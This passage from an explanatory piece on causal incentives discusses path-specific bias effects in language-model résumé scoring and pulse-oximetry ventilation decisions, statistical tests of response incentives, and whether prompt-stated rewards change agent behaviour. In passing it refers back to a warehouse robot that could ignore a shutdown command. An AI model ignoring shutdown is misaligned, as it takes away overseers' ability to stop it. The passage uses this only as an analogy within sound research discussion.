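An audit that compared only average scores would have passed the models in the last row. An employer might be able to defend effects that run only through qualifications as job-related, but few combinations had only those effects.

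The first row needs explaining, because a model can't respond directly to information it isn't given. Yu and colleagues think the models infer gender or race from names, education and other details. But names and education are mediators in their graph, so an effect that passes through them should count as indirect. The most likely explanation is that the mediators in the analysis are less detailed than the résumés. For variables with many categories, the researchers merged the categories into broader groups, so some of what a particular name reveals about gender could be missing from the measured indirect path and be counted as a direct effect. If so, the models are still treating people differently, but the 49 cases may belong to the proxy path.

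The results for photographs are easier to interpret. Adding a synthetic photograph to the same kind of résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, by Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), applies path-specific effects to decisions by doctors. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, and it tends to overestimate it for people with dark skin. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this affects who receives invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient, and for how long. They used records of 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States and 4,897 from a single hospital in Boston. Positive values mean more or longer ventilation for Black patients than for white ones:

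| Effect of race | US hospitals | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On ventilation rate, through oxygen readings | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| On ventilation time, through oxygen readings | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |
| Direct, on ventilation rate | Negative | Positive |
| Direct, on ventilation time | Positive | Negative |

The path through oxygen readings had little effect on whether doctors ventilated a patient, perhaps because they had other information, but it had a larger effect on how long ventilation lasted. The direct effects had opposite signs in the two sets of records, so they don't support a general claim about how doctors treat Black patients. Ignoring other measurements taken after admission, such as blood tests and temperature, could exaggerate the effect through oxygen readings or reverse it.

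The extra hours may not all be due to the device. The mediator includes the oximeter reading, a more accurate blood test and the difference between them, so it reflects real differences in patients' oxygen levels as well as measurement errors.

### Testing the response incentive

Neither fairness study tests whether training rewards a response to a protected attribute. Yu and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to score résumés, so the graph of the hiring task does not include the objectives those models were trained on. In the hospital study, clinicians made the decisions. An effect of race in a finished model may come from an incentive, a pattern learned in pretraining or an accident of training, and measuring the effect doesn't show which.

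To test the response-incentive criterion directly, researchers would generate data from a known causal model, train many predictors on the data, and change the attribute to see which predictors respond. *MONA* came fairly close by swapping applicants' nationalities in its loan experiment, but that experiment was designed to evaluate a training method.

Such a test would have to allow for chance. In the university example, gender is not a requisite observation, so an optimal model can ignore it. Suppose the university trains a model on 50 men and 50 women from the same kind of school, whose grades have a standard deviation of 8. If the model predicts the average grade for each gender, chance alone will produce a gap between the two predictions with a standard deviation of

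$$8 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}} = 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

A gap of one or two points would therefore be normal, even though training offers no lasting reward for it. With 5,000 students of each gender, the figure falls to 0.16. The gap between racial groups would settle at about 3 points, because it comes from the schools they attended. The criterion thus predicts that only the response to gender will shrink as the data grow. A university with only 100 past students could still train a model that treats men and women differently.

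### Incentives that exist only in the prompt

People sometimes try to motivate a finished language model by promising it a bonus. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, argues that a stated incentive changes nothing unless it enters the agent's decision problem. Let $I$ stand for the incentives in force, $\mathcal{A}$ for the actions available, $\omega$ for the uncertain outcome and $u$ for the agent's payoff. The agent solves

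$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}[u(a, \omega) \mid I].$$

If changing $I$ doesn't change the available actions, the payoffs or the agent's beliefs about the outcome, it doesn't change the best action either. For example, a budget that the agent can't spend is not an incentive for the agent. Su calls the result trivial but useful as a check.

The causal graph leads to the same conclusion. If nothing connects a promise in the prompt to the utility, an optimal policy can ignore the promise, just as the warehouse robot could at first ignore the shutdown command.

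A trained model might respond to the promise anyway, because people in its training data worked harder when somebody paid them. Su allows for this and tested it in 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks. Motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though a study of this size can't rule out a small one. A policy that changed the resources available to the agents raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This is consistent with the argument, but it is weak evidence that the agents were responding to an incentive, because a stronger model or more computation would help an agent whether or not it responds to rewards.
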